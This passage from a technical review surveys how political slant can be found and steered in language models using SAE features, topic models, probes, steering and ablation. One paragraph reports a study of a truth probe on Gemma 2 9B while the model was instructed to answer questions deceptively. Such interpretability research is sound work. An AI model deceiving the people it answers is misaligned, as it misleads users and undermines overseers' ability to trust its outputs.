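For three Claude models, it reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions still contained many false claims, and further training didn't reduce them. General themes were more reliable than details. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Both findings are encouraging for topical properties, which are themes and should persist from token to token.

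Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough for the reconstructor to rebuild an activation without being true. For example, "a Republican senator attacks the budget" might let the reconstructor rebuild the activation for any angry speech about spending. The description's political slant would then be wrong even though the reconstruction succeeded.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by intervention. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description of its activations to refer to a mouse. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show a causal connection, but not that the description's wording is the right account of it.

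The closest evidence on broad properties comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used an autoencoder to describe Qwen3-8B's activations as it read blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English. They then asked Qwen to name the blogger's age group, the period of the book or the learner's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read the descriptions than the text itself. The activations evidently contained information that Qwen could not easily report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so for these traits, having a stronger model read the text would be more useful than examining the weaker model's activations.

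Bazzani and Mossing also found that rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, while doing so throughout training made them vague. They also found that averaging activations over many tokens before describing them can bring out a property present at every token, though it weakens one that appears at only a few. Averaging may therefore help reveal political slant in a long article. To test this, a researcher could describe the activations from the matched left and right statements about the same events, then ask readers who see only the descriptions which side each statement took.

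## Topic models built from a model's features

A topic model finds themes in a collection of texts without needing labels. Most topic models count words, but researchers have recently built some from SAE features. Features can respond to tone as well as vocabulary, so such a model might separate left-wing from right-wing writing in unlabelled texts.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which dates from 2003. In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and a document is a mixture of topics. Suppose there are four words and two topics:

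| Word | Politics topic | Football topic | Document that is 75% politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| tax | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| vote | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| goal | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| referee | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

LDA assumes that every document came about in three steps:

1. Draw the document's mix of topics, such as 75% politics and 25% football, from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of proportions that add up to 1.
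2. For each word, pick a topic at random according to the mix.
3. Pick the word at random according to that topic's probabilities.

The probability of "vote" in this document is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.325. If "vote" appears, it came from the politics topic with probability 0.3/0.325, or 92%. Researchers start with only the documents, so they search for the topics and mixes that make the observed words most probable. Words that often occur in the same documents end up in the same topic. The researcher chooses the number of topics and names each one after reading its most probable words.

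LDA ignores word order. "The tax is fair and its critics are dishonest" has the same word counts as "The tax is dishonest and its critics are fair", so LDA gives both the same mix of topics although their slants are opposite. It can pick up slant when the two sides use different words, such as "death tax" and "estate tax". Tone is harder to pick up, because people express anger or sarcasm in many different words that seldom occur together. Short texts make this worse. In one set of Reddit comments, Zheng and colleagues were left with an average of 6.8 words per comment after removing rare words and other clutter.

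### How a small transformer learns topics

Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, worked out where a transformer would store topics if its training text came from a topic model. Their artificial text is simpler than the text LDA assumes. Each topic has v equally likely words, and no word belongs to two topics. Each document is infinitely long and draws equally on several topics. The transformer has a single attention layer, with no MLP or residual stream, and learns to fill in masked words. To make the mathematics manageable, Li and colleagues fixed some parts of the model and calculated the best values for the others.

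They first trained only the embeddings, with attention spread evenly over the document. At the optimum, a word's average dot product with the words of its own topic is higher than its average with the words of any other topic by

1 / (v(1 − (1 − c)p))

where p is the share of words selected for masking and c is the share of those that the model sees unchanged. With ten words per topic, p = 0.15 and c = 0.1, the difference is 0.116.

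This result is weaker than it sounds. The average for a word's own topic includes the word's dot product with itself, so embeddings in which each word resembles only itself also satisfy the theorem. In an infinitely long document, every word of a topic appears at its true frequency, so the model can predict masked words by copying the document's word frequencies, without learning which words belong together.

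The result for attention doesn't have this loophole. Li and colleagues gave every word a different, fixed embedding and trained the value matrix, which here determines how much seeing one word raises the prediction of another. With a very small penalty on large weights, the best matrix has one value for all pairs of words from the same topic and a lower value for all other pairs. With the same settings, the gap between the two values is again 0.116.

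They then fixed this matrix and calculated the best attention weights. On average, a word of the same topic should get at least 0.58(τ − 1) times as much attention as a word of another topic, where τ is the number of topics in a document. The 0.58 assumes the same masking settings, and the theorem holds only in the limit where τ is very large and the total number of topics is much larger than τ.

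Real models show a milder version of this pattern. Li and colleagues fitted LDA to Wikipedia, assigned each word to a single topic and examined five pretrained models, including BERT. Attention between different words was 1.2 to 2.1 times as high when the words shared a topic as when they didn't. In a copy of BERT with random weights, the ratio was 1.00.

The theory helps explain why a model also learns about topics when it learns to predict words. It doesn't extend to slant, because topics in the theory have no words in common, whereas the two sides of an argument about taxes use mostly the same words.

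### Deriving the SAE loss from a topic model

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that an SAE already is a topic model. They use document embeddings, in which a model represents a whole text as a single vector h. Their version of LDA builds this vector from topic directions instead of building a document from words:

1. Draw the text's mix of topics, as in LDA.
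2. Draw a number of contributions. For each, pick a topic from the mix, a direction close to that topic's average direction, and a positive strength.
3. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results, and add some random noise. The total is h.

For a given mix of topics, the average embedding is a weighted sum of topic directions, just as the average word frequencies in LDA are a weighted sum of the topics' word probabilities.

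To get from here to an SAE, Girrbach and Akata assume that all contributions from a topic point in exactly the same direction. Their strengths then add up to a single number z for each topic, and

h = Dz + noise

where the columns of D are the topic directions. This has the same form as the SAE's decoder.

They also assume that the contributions become more numerous and individually weaker, and that the strengths of different topics vary independently. The total strength s = z₁ + … + zₘ then follows a gamma distribution. With one choice of parameter, this becomes an exponential distribution, in which the probability of s is proportional to e^(−βs). They treat all mixes of topics as equally likely.

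The last step is to find the most probable z for a given h. By Bayes' rule, the probability of z given h is proportional to the probability of h given z, multiplied by the probability of z before seeing h. If the noise follows a bell curve with variance σ², this product is

e^(−|h − Dz|²/2σ²) × e^(−β(z₁ + … + zₘ))

Taking the logarithm and changing the sign turns this into a quantity to minimise:

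|h − Dz|²/2σ² + β(z₁ + … + zₘ)

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss with an L1 penalty, where λ = 2σ²β. If σ² = 0.1 and β = 1, then λ = 0.2, the value that reduced the strength for arithmetic from 2 to 1.9 in the earlier example. On this view, the SAE understates strengths because using the L1 penalty amounts to assuming that weak contributions are more common than strong ones. For TopK SAEs, Girrbach and Akata replace this assumption with a fixed limit on the number of active topics.

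Two steps of Girrbach and Akata's derivation don't quite fit together. They treat the topics' shares of the total strength as equal to the text's underlying mix, although the shares vary randomly around it. This approximation requires a parameter κ to be large, but they then set κ to 1 to get the exponential distribution. The SAE loss isn't affected, because assuming an exponential distribution for each strength gives the same formula directly. But the connection to LDA's mixes is looser than the derivation suggests.

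### Does the derivation show that features can't steer?

Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE features are thematic components rather than directions for steering a model. This conclusion depends on their initial assumption that an embedding is a sum of *topic* contributions. The mathematics requires only a sum of directions with suitably distributed strengths, and those directions could equally represent grammar, tone or slant. Girrbach and Akata describe their assumption as an instance of the linear representation hypothesis, which is also the usual reason to expect steering to work.

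Whether a direction can steer a model depends on how later layers respond to a change in the activation along it. The derivation describes how an embedding is composed but doesn't include later layers, so it can't show whether a direction can steer the model. Other researchers have observed in experiments that steering with single features often fails.

Girrbach and Akata's own experiments support the claim that features make good themes. They trained SAEs on five text collections, learned which words go with each feature, and merged the features into a chosen number of topics. In one test, a language model was given five of a topic's top words plus one from another topic, and had to pick out the word from the other topic. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54% of the time on the SAE's topics and 45% on those from the best of eight other topic models, compared with 17% for guessing. With 500 topics,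 the figures were 40% for the SAE and 32% for the best alternative.

They also acknowledge that document embeddings encode sentiment, style and length, which the features may pick up along with themes. That is a drawback for someone who wants only themes, but it means the features might also capture slant.

### Mechanistic topic models

Zheng and colleagues keep the SAE and the topic model separate. They run each document through Gemma 2 9B and use an existing SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 10. For each feature, they count the tokens where its strength exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the 80th percentile of the feature's non-zero strengths on the SAE's training data. If the threshold is 3 and a feature's strengths on six tokens are 0, 4, 1, 5, 0 and 3.5, its count is 3.

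They discard features whose labels refer to grammar, formatting or programming, along with very common ones. About 8,750 remain, and the method works poorly without this filter. The counts then go into one of three topic models:

- mLDA is ordinary LDA with features in place of words.
- mETM represents each topic as a point in activation space and uses the SAE's encoder to calculate how likely each feature is there.
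- mBERTopic adds up each document's feature directions, weighted by their counts, and groups similar documents into clusters.

A topic is then a list of feature labels, such as "expressions of disbelief or surprise", instead of a list of words. Standard measures of topic quality can't easily compare the two kinds of list, so Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge. It read a document and the topics that two models had assigned to it, then chose the set that better captured the document's meaning. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

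They tested eight data sets and presented the topics both as lists and as one-sentence summaries. A feature-based model came first in 14 of the 16 combinations. The advantage was largest on emotional Reddit comments, poems and short stories, where feature-based models led their word-based counterparts by 195 points on average, equivalent to winning about 75% of comparisons. A study with 68 people on two of the data sets produced rankings similar to the judge's, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.95.

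The judge and the participants had instructions to consider emotion and style as well as subject matter. This is reasonable if tone is part of what a researcher wants to find, but it favours models that can represent tone. Word-based models did better on some data sets when scored with older measures of whether a topic's items belong together.

On summaries of bills from the US Congress, all three word-based models beat their feature-based versions when the judge saw lists, and ordinary LDA led mLDA by 192 points. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the precision of keywords. Over 70% of mLDA's topics also applied to nearly the same documents as an LDA topic. The summaries are neutral in tone, so features could add little beyond the subject matter.

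The result was different for online arguments from 1990s internet newsgroups. LDA found a general political topic with words such as "law", "government" and "rights", while the corresponding mLDA topic included features for negative feelings about authority, extremist language and criticism of political parties. The mLDA topic combined politics with a critical tone, which resembles political charge more than slant, since both sides criticise the government.

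### Steering with a whole topic

Zheng and colleagues also use topics to steer the model, although one would expect this to fail based on Girrbach and Akata's conclusion. They add up the directions of a topic's features, each weighted by the feature's importance in the topic, and scale the result to length 1. At every layer and token, they remove the activation's existing component along this direction and add a chosen amount.

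One topic from the congressional bills combined features for immigration status, government policy and labour conditions. When steered towards it, the model continued the prompt "A text about" with a description of temporary residents in the United States. To test this more widely, the researchers generated equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts for each topic and asked GPT-4o mini which text fitted the topic best. With mLDA's topics, it chose a steered text 84% to 99% of the time, depending on the data set, where 50% would mean steering had no effect.

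Steering made the text less fluent, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when the unsteered model assigns a text lower probability. Perplexity was about 6.2 without steering, between 7.5 and 8.9 at a steering strength of 30, and between 11 and 20 at a strength of 50. Zheng and colleagues describe fluency as close to normal, which is fair for weak steering. But the judge chose a text at strength 40 or 50 in over 60% of comparisons, so much of the success came with a noticeable loss of fluency.

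These results contradict the broad claim that SAE features aren't directions for steering, but they are compatible with the narrower claim, which Girrbach and Akata also make, that single features are poor controls. Vectors built from all of a topic's features favoured documents on that topic more strongly than vectors built from its top one, five or ten. Perhaps each feature captures only part of a theme, and the model responds better to the whole. The baseline was unsteered text, though, so the results don't show that topic vectors steer better than a direction built from labelled examples. It is also easier to show that a text has moved towards the topic of immigration than towards one side of the immigration debate.

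### MonoTM

A feature can be good for sorting documents even if people can't describe it. In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) tested this by training SAEs on document embeddings and having a language model label each feature. Using only the label, a second model predicted which of 60 documents activated the feature, when half of them did. Joh and Yu considered a label reliable if these predictions had an F1 score of at least 0.8.

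For SAEs with 2,048 features, raising the number active per document from 8 to 32 reduced the share of features with reliable labels from 35% to 14% on the newsgroup posts. Yet the accuracy with which LDA based on the features recovered each post's newsgroup rose from about 56% to 66%. Using only reliably labelled features generally made the results worse.

Joh and Yu's method, MonoTM, therefore estimates topics and describes them in separate steps. It first runs LDA on all the features to estimate each document's mix of topics. It then keeps those mixes fixed and calculates which reliably labelled features best describe each topic. Averaged over a range of SAE settings, LDA on features assigned 68% of newsgroup posts correctly, compared with 58% for the best other topic model and 37% for LDA on words. The advantage was small on scientific abstracts, and LDA on words had a higher overall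 F1 on Reuters news stories.

MonoTM's topics for political newsgroups are mostly debates. One topic got the name "Gun rights" from word-based methods and "American culture wars" from MonoTM's feature labels, which covered distrust of government, arguments about homosexuality and disputes over gun control. The top words for the same topic included "cramer", "clayton" and "optilink", which look like one frequent poster's name and email address. The feature labels seem to describe the dispute better, but they don't divide the posts into sides.

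Requiring reliable labels could even hide slant. In the Middle East newsgroup, the feature most strongly associated with the main topic was labeled "Israeli policy critique with Nazi analogies", and this label failed the reliability test. Joh and Yu checked whether MonoTM's remaining features covered what had been left out, and the closest match was "Israeli-Palestinian conflict, criticism, and political dispute". They consider this a near-duplicate. It does identify the same subject, but unlike the discarded label, it doesn't specify a side, which matters for detecting slant.

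### Would slant become its own topic?

A small example shows what determines the answer. Suppose a collection contains left-wing and right-wing texts on taxes and on guns, in equal numbers. Each text has ten feature counts: eight from a feature for its subject and two from a general feature for its side. With only two topics, a model could divide the texts by subject or by side. The log-likelihood per text, which is higher for a better fit, would be:

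- by subject: 8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.1 = −6.4
- by side: 8 ln 0.4 + 2 ln 0.2 = −10.5

The topics would therefore be taxes and guns, even though the features contain perfect information about slant.

With four topics, two solutions fit equally well, at −5.0. One has separate topics for taxes, guns, left and right, so each text mixes a subject with a side. The other has a topic for each combination, such as left-wing texts on taxes. Researchers usually set LDA so that each document tends to have few topics, which favours the combinations. But with ten subjects, the combinations would need 20 topics, while separate subjects and sides would need only 12. If the researcher asked for 12 topics, left and right would probably appear as separate topics.

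So slant is most likely to emerge when a collection covers many subjects, the number of topics is limited, and the same features indicate a political side across subjects. The last condition is the most doubtful, because the clearly partisan features that Tam found represented narrower themes, such as voting rights. A topic model built on such features would be more likely to find each party's favourite subjects than a general left-right division.

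Each method's design also affects what it can find. mBERTopic puts each document in a single cluster, so it can't assign both a subject and a side. Girrbach and Akata merge features whose typical words have similar meanings, which would tend to combine the two sides of the gun debate. Zheng and colleagues' filter removes features active on more than 1% of the SAE's training data. It would remove a feature as common as the one for political news in GPT-2, which is active on 2.3% of tokens and could be a sign of political charge.

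The matched statements from Hu and colleagues, which give a left-wing and a right-wing view of the same event, would make a good test. A researcher could fit a topic model to them without the labels, then use the labels for half the events to find the topic whose weight differs most between the two sides. If that topic also separated left from right on the other events, including subjects missing from the first half, it would be tracking something close to slant. Running the same test with plain LDA would show whether the words alone are enough.

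## Testing whether the model uses a direction

A probe can detect information that has no effect on what the model writes. Suppose a later step sets how partisan the next word is by computing u·h, where h is the activation and u is a fixed vector. Adding αv to h, where v is the direction being tested and α is a number, changes the result by α(u·v). If u = (1, 0), changing the second number in h doesn't change the result, even if a probe can predict an author's party perfectly from that number.

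In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties from BERT's representations and measured the effect on its predictions. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance to BERT's predictions.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used an SAE to split the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features by their overlap with the probe and, separately, by how much a small change in each would affect the model's answer. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for overlap with the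 probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. On held-out statements, removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 12% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for those that ranked high only for overlap, so the latter also had some influence.

### Steering and ablation

To test a direction, researchers change activations along it while the model runs. If v has length 1, steering is

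h′ = h + αv

and ablation is

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Steering tests whether more of the property changes the text, while ablation removes the property's direction to test whether the model depends on it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) ablates several directions at once with h′ = h − VVᵀh, where the columns of V are the directions, written as perpendicular unit vectors.

Ablation can remove too much when directions overlap. In the two-number example, the activation for "Socialism is", (2.5, 2), contains 2.5 units of political charge, but interference from abstractness raises its projection onto the charge direction to 3.1. Ablation subtracts all 3.1 units and leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is 1 unit of abstractness and −0.6 units of charge. A projection of zero can also be unusual. If the projection averages m over ordinary texts, adding mv back after the ablation probably disturbs the model less.

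Researchers also have to choose a layer, the tokens to change and a strength, α. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) sets α separately for each layer and token, although many researchers use one value throughout. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) built steering vectors for eight kinds of social bias from 300 examples each. It steered at the layer where the classes were easiest to separate and chose the strength on a validation set. Using a validation set to choose the strength is reasonable, but that layer may come too late in the model for steering to have much influence.

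A steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the model's activations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports an average activation length of about 1,577 in a small Qwen model and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a vector of length 10 would hardly affect the Qwen model but could change Llama a great deal.

A strong enough push in almost any direction will change the text, so researchers also need to measure side effects. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the average over neutral sentences of

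K = Σ p₀ ln(p₀ / p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of each possible next token before and after steering. If steering changes two equally likely words to 60% and 40%, K is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. Comparing two directions at the same K prevents one from winning just because it disturbs the model more.

### The best probe may be a poor steering direction

In the example with correlated noise, political charge raised only the first number, but the best probe was (1, −0.9). Scaled to length 1, that probe is (0.74, −0.67). Adding it raises political charge by 0.74 and also lowers the second number, which might make the text less formal. Adding the difference in means, (1, 0), raises political charge by 1 and doesn't change the second number.

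Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared directions of the form

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

which approach the difference in means as λ grows. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best with larger values of λ than probing did, in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and property they tried. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did at the same K. For sentiment the two were about equally effective, and directions in between did better. Most of that extra gain disappeared when the researchers matched the texts used for fitting to those used for steering.

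This matters for the political experiments because Tam, like Kim and colleagues, steered with probe weights. Tam's difference in means had a much lower AUC than the logistic probe, but it could still have steered the model better.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that how well steering works correlates strongly with simple measures of the separation between two classes. This is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's result, since well-separated properties may be easier to steer in general even if the direction that best separates a given property's classes isn't the best one to add.

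### Political essays

Kim and colleagues steered with the probes they had trained on lawmakers' names. They replaced the output x of each chosen attention head with

x′ = x + ασθ

where θ contains the probe's weights and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations. Negative values of α should make the text more liberal and positive values more conservative. They changed the 16 to 96 most predictive heads at every token the model generated.

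Each essay began "Regarding [issue], I believe that". There was one essay for each combination of three models, nine issues, six numbers of heads and seven strengths from −30 to 30, or 1,134 in total. GPT-4o rated each essay's slant on a seven-point scale. To check its ratings, three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans rated a random sample of the essays. GPT-4o's agreement with their average rating was 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

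The correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. These figures come from runs that changed 64 or more attention heads, which worked better than runs that changed fewer. Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion, and least reliable on free speech and trust in science. Steering also affected essay length on some issues. For example, essays on gun control and climate change tended to be longer when steered to the left.

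Steering sometimes added a position without removing the opposite one. At a strength of 20, Llama 2's statement on same-sex marriage first supports everyone's freedom to marry whomever they choose, then says that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

Kim and colleagues also tested two events that happened after Llama 2's training data ended, a nuclear energy law and a strike by American car workers. They gave the model a list of neutral facts about each. The correlations were 0.479 and 0.470, with 21 essays per event. The model supported the nuclear law on environmental grounds when steered left, and for reducing reliance on Russia and China when steered right. It can't have memorised these arguments from coverage of the law, so the direction seems to affect how the model argues as well as which known opinions it repeats.

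In Llama 2, changing heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540, while changing heads in layers 22 to 32 gave −0.022. Yet some of the later heads predict lawmakers' positions well, and one is among the ten best. This is the clearest political example of information that a probe can read but that has little effect on the text. Changes in late layers have fewer layers left to act through, so the result doesn't show that the model never uses those heads.

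GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of the essays coherent in all three models when the strength exceeded 30 in either direction. At −50, one of Mistral's essays on abortion ended by repeating "or are not able to work". Coherence probably declines gradually, so some essays near the ends of the main range may also be less coherent.

Positive and negative strengths moved the essays in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the effect isn't just damage to the model. However, a random direction could also happen to overlap with slant and move the text left or right. Steering with many random directions would show how large such accidental effects usually are.

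### Sentence openings and invented quotations

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at layer 18 on 150 prompts, most of them about issues that divide the two parties. The size of the push was 15–30% of the length of the activation. These are some of the published results:

| Prompt | Pushed left | Pushed right | As expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | give everyone fair coverage | be "a nightmare for taxpayers" | yes |
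| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | raise pay for 41 million workers | cost the average family $1,200 a year | yes |
| Bernie Sanders represents | the party's progressive wing | "the radical left" | yes |
| Repealing Obamacare would | be "reckless" | raise costs for people who are already ill | only on the left |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a "grave threat" to democracy | constitutional | no, reversed |

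The push to the right failed on Obamacare, because both answers oppose repeal, which is the liberal position. Tam presents the answers as a change of tone, since they take the same position. On court-packing, the push to the left produced an argument against adding judges, and the push to the right produced a defence of adding them.

One possible reason is that a steering vector can fail on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others, as Tan and colleagues found in 2024 (cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). How Tam scaled the pushes may also matter. Tam describes their size both as a share of the activation's length and as proportional to its existing projection onto the direction. If the second description is literally true, a positive setting would push an activation that already leans left even further left.

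Steered answers also contained quotations that Tam could not trace to the people named. When steered right, the model quoted the Republican congressman Mo Brooks predicting a tax increase of 20–30% under Medicare for All, and when steered left, it quoted Barack Obama warning at a fundraiser against court-packing. Tam considers this the most serious effect, because readers may believe a false quotation from a plausible source. But the published examples don't show whether steering made inventions more common or only changed who was quoted, because they include no unsteered answers and one answer generated under ablation also had an invented byline.

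The answers to some prompts with no explicit political content changed too. Asked for the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa, among others, when pushed right. Tam reports no effect on questions about home energy or which car to buy. The car answers did differ, but not in a way that suggests a political shift. The model named a Honda CR-V when pushed left and gave a list including a Tesla and a Toyota Prius when pushed right. Tam concludes that the direction matters only for culturally loaded subjects, but five published examples are too few to establish that.

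Ablating the partisan direction had uneven results. The answer about Bernie Sanders became a plain biography, but the answer about Medicare for All called the policy "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the model's bias may be spread through its weights, that partisanship may have more than one dimension, or that later layers may restore what ablation removed.

The choice of zero may be part of the problem. In Tam's related study of base and instruction-tuned models, similar unfinished sentences had an average partisan score of 0.169. Setting that score to zero moves the activation to the left by about as much as the difference between the average Republican and Democratic tweets (0.166). Setting it to the average for unfinished sentences would be a more neutral test.

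The pushes were also very large compared with the difference between the parties. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's average activation length for this model is 35, so the smallest push, at 15%, had a length of about 5. That is roughly 30 times the difference between the parties, assuming that Tam's direction has length 1. The average may be too high for ordinary tokens because it includes the chat markup at the start of each prompt, but even if typical activations were a fifth as long, the smallest push would be about six times the difference. The experiment therefore shows how the model behaves far outside the range of normal tweets, and is weaker evidence of whether it relies on the direction when reading and writing normally.

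Tam doesn't report blind ratings, how many of the 150 prompts produced the expected change, or a comparison with random directions. The examples make it likely that the direction affects political content, but they don't show how reliably, or whether other directions would have similar effects.

### Steering across languages

Gurgurov and colleagues used the Political Compass Test to measure the effect of steering. They steered 256 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a quarter of the total, with the difference in means between liberal and conservative English texts. In English, the scores moved in the intended direction for all 11 wordings of the instructions, which makes the result much harder to attribute to a quirk of one prompt.

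The same English directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that the model shares some political information between languages. But steering often stopped the model from giving a usable answer. The table shows the average number of unusable answers to the test's 62 propositions:

| Language | No steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
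| English | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

More than half of the Turkish answers were unusable after liberal steering. If the scoring ignores unusable answers, the score could change even if the other answers stayed the same. Comparing only the propositions that the model answered both with and without steering would avoid this problem. The English and Slovenian results are more reliable because few answers were unusable.

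The steering was strong here as well. These results used a strength of 25, which means each head moved by 25 standard deviations of its normal variation along the direction. Smaller pushes might have preserved more of the answers.

### Can SAE features steer?

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) then tested features related to social bias more systematically. In *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus (2024) shows how the model completes the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" when a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" is set to different strengths. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's summary of the results, steering worked within a limited range of strengths and damaged the model's abilities outside it. Steering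 also had unintended effects, and a feature's effect on the text didn't always match what activated it.

AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in 2025, was more discouraging. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, explain how it works. A language model scores each steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

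3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A text with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues found that SAE features did worse than simple baselines, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor labels were largely to blame. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B with the tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, including one on politics. They also chose a strength for each feature separately, where AxBench had used one strength for all. To steer, they fixed a feature's strength at α and kept the part of the activation that the SAE could not rebuild. This is equivalent to

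h′ = h + (α − z)d

where z is the feature's original strength and d is its direction. With labels from several of the forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. They still did worse than prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results show that well-chosen features can steer a model, but not that an SAE has a good feature for any given concept. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so concepts without a good feature dropped out. The tags were also simpler than the original labels, which improved the results of prompting too. A researcher who wants to steer political charge can't swap it for a concept that the SAE represents better.

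Prompting is a strong alternative to steering for changing a model's political answers. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) instructed seven leading models to adopt various ideologies and collected 63,700 answers to a political questionnaire. The instructions accounted for 88% of the variation on economic questions and 93% on social ones, while differences between models accounted for under 3%. These percentages are high partly because the instructions included extreme positions. Still, a paragraph of instructions may be enough if the aim is just to make a model sound conservative. In research, steering is mainly useful for testing what a direction does.

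### When a feature's label is misleading

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that other strengths can give a different picture. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active when the model denied having thoughts or feelings because it was an AI. If the feature simply controlled these disclaimers, adding more of it should have kept them common. Instead, they became less common in both directions:

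| Steering strength | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| 500 | 34.4% |
| 1,000 | 0% |

At a strength of 500, the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. A standard check for loops and very short answers found no problems with any of the 96 answers, but most were repetitive, and only 12 passed the researchers' stricter test of coherence.

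A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share using a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%. About 89% of the answers at this strength passed the coherence test. The drop in disclaimers was predictable from the feature's label, but the use of "we" was not.

It is unclear how common this is. Another Qwen feature responded much as its label suggested, and a search through the 50 top-ranked features found no other coherent switches of voice. Many features might have been hard to judge because the text broke down before any switch could appear. Even an accurate description of the texts that activate a political feature may not predict what steering with it will do. A feature that responds to complaints about government might produce more complaints, a speech in defence of government or repetitive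 nonsense, depending on the steering strength.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also ran one of the better tests with random directions. Suppressing three Qwen features together sometimes made the model fill recipes and repair instructions with meaningless codes. They compared this with 50 random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with the random directions. The random directions still harmed the answers, reducing the variety of words by about a third.

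### What a convincing test needs

A good way to test a direction for political charge is to fit it on some subjects and use it to steer the model on others. If the direction represents charge, adding it should make text about the new subjects more politically loaded without consistently shifting the text to the left or right. Subtracting it should make the text less loaded.

The researcher would repeat the test with control directions. If the tested direction is no different from the controls, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger effect than all of 19 controls, or 1 in 100 with 99 controls. Random directions are a fairly weak control, because activations vary mostly along a small share of directions and a random one overlaps little with those. Directions fitted to shuffled labels are a stricter control, because they tend to follow the directions along which activations vary most. A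 direction for non-political anger would test whether the effect is specific to politics.

The researcher should start with strengths found in ordinary text, perhaps one or two standard deviations, and increase them until the model's output becomes incoherent. A steady change at low strengths would be better evidence than a large one at 25 standard deviations. The controls should match the tested direction's side effect on neutral sentences, measured by K, because directions of equal length can do very different amounts of damage. The researcher should also report refusals, repetition, length and factual errors at each strength. If fluency falls as charge rises, some of the apparent effect may come from incoherent text.

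Finally, people with different political views should rate steered and unsteered texts in random order, without knowing which direction or strength produced them. They would score charge, slant, anger and coherence separately. A language model could rate the remaining texts if it agreed with these raters on texts from each condition, including texts damaged by steering. High agreement on ordinary essays would not guarantee agreement on the damaged texts.

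## How instruction tuning and personas change political directions

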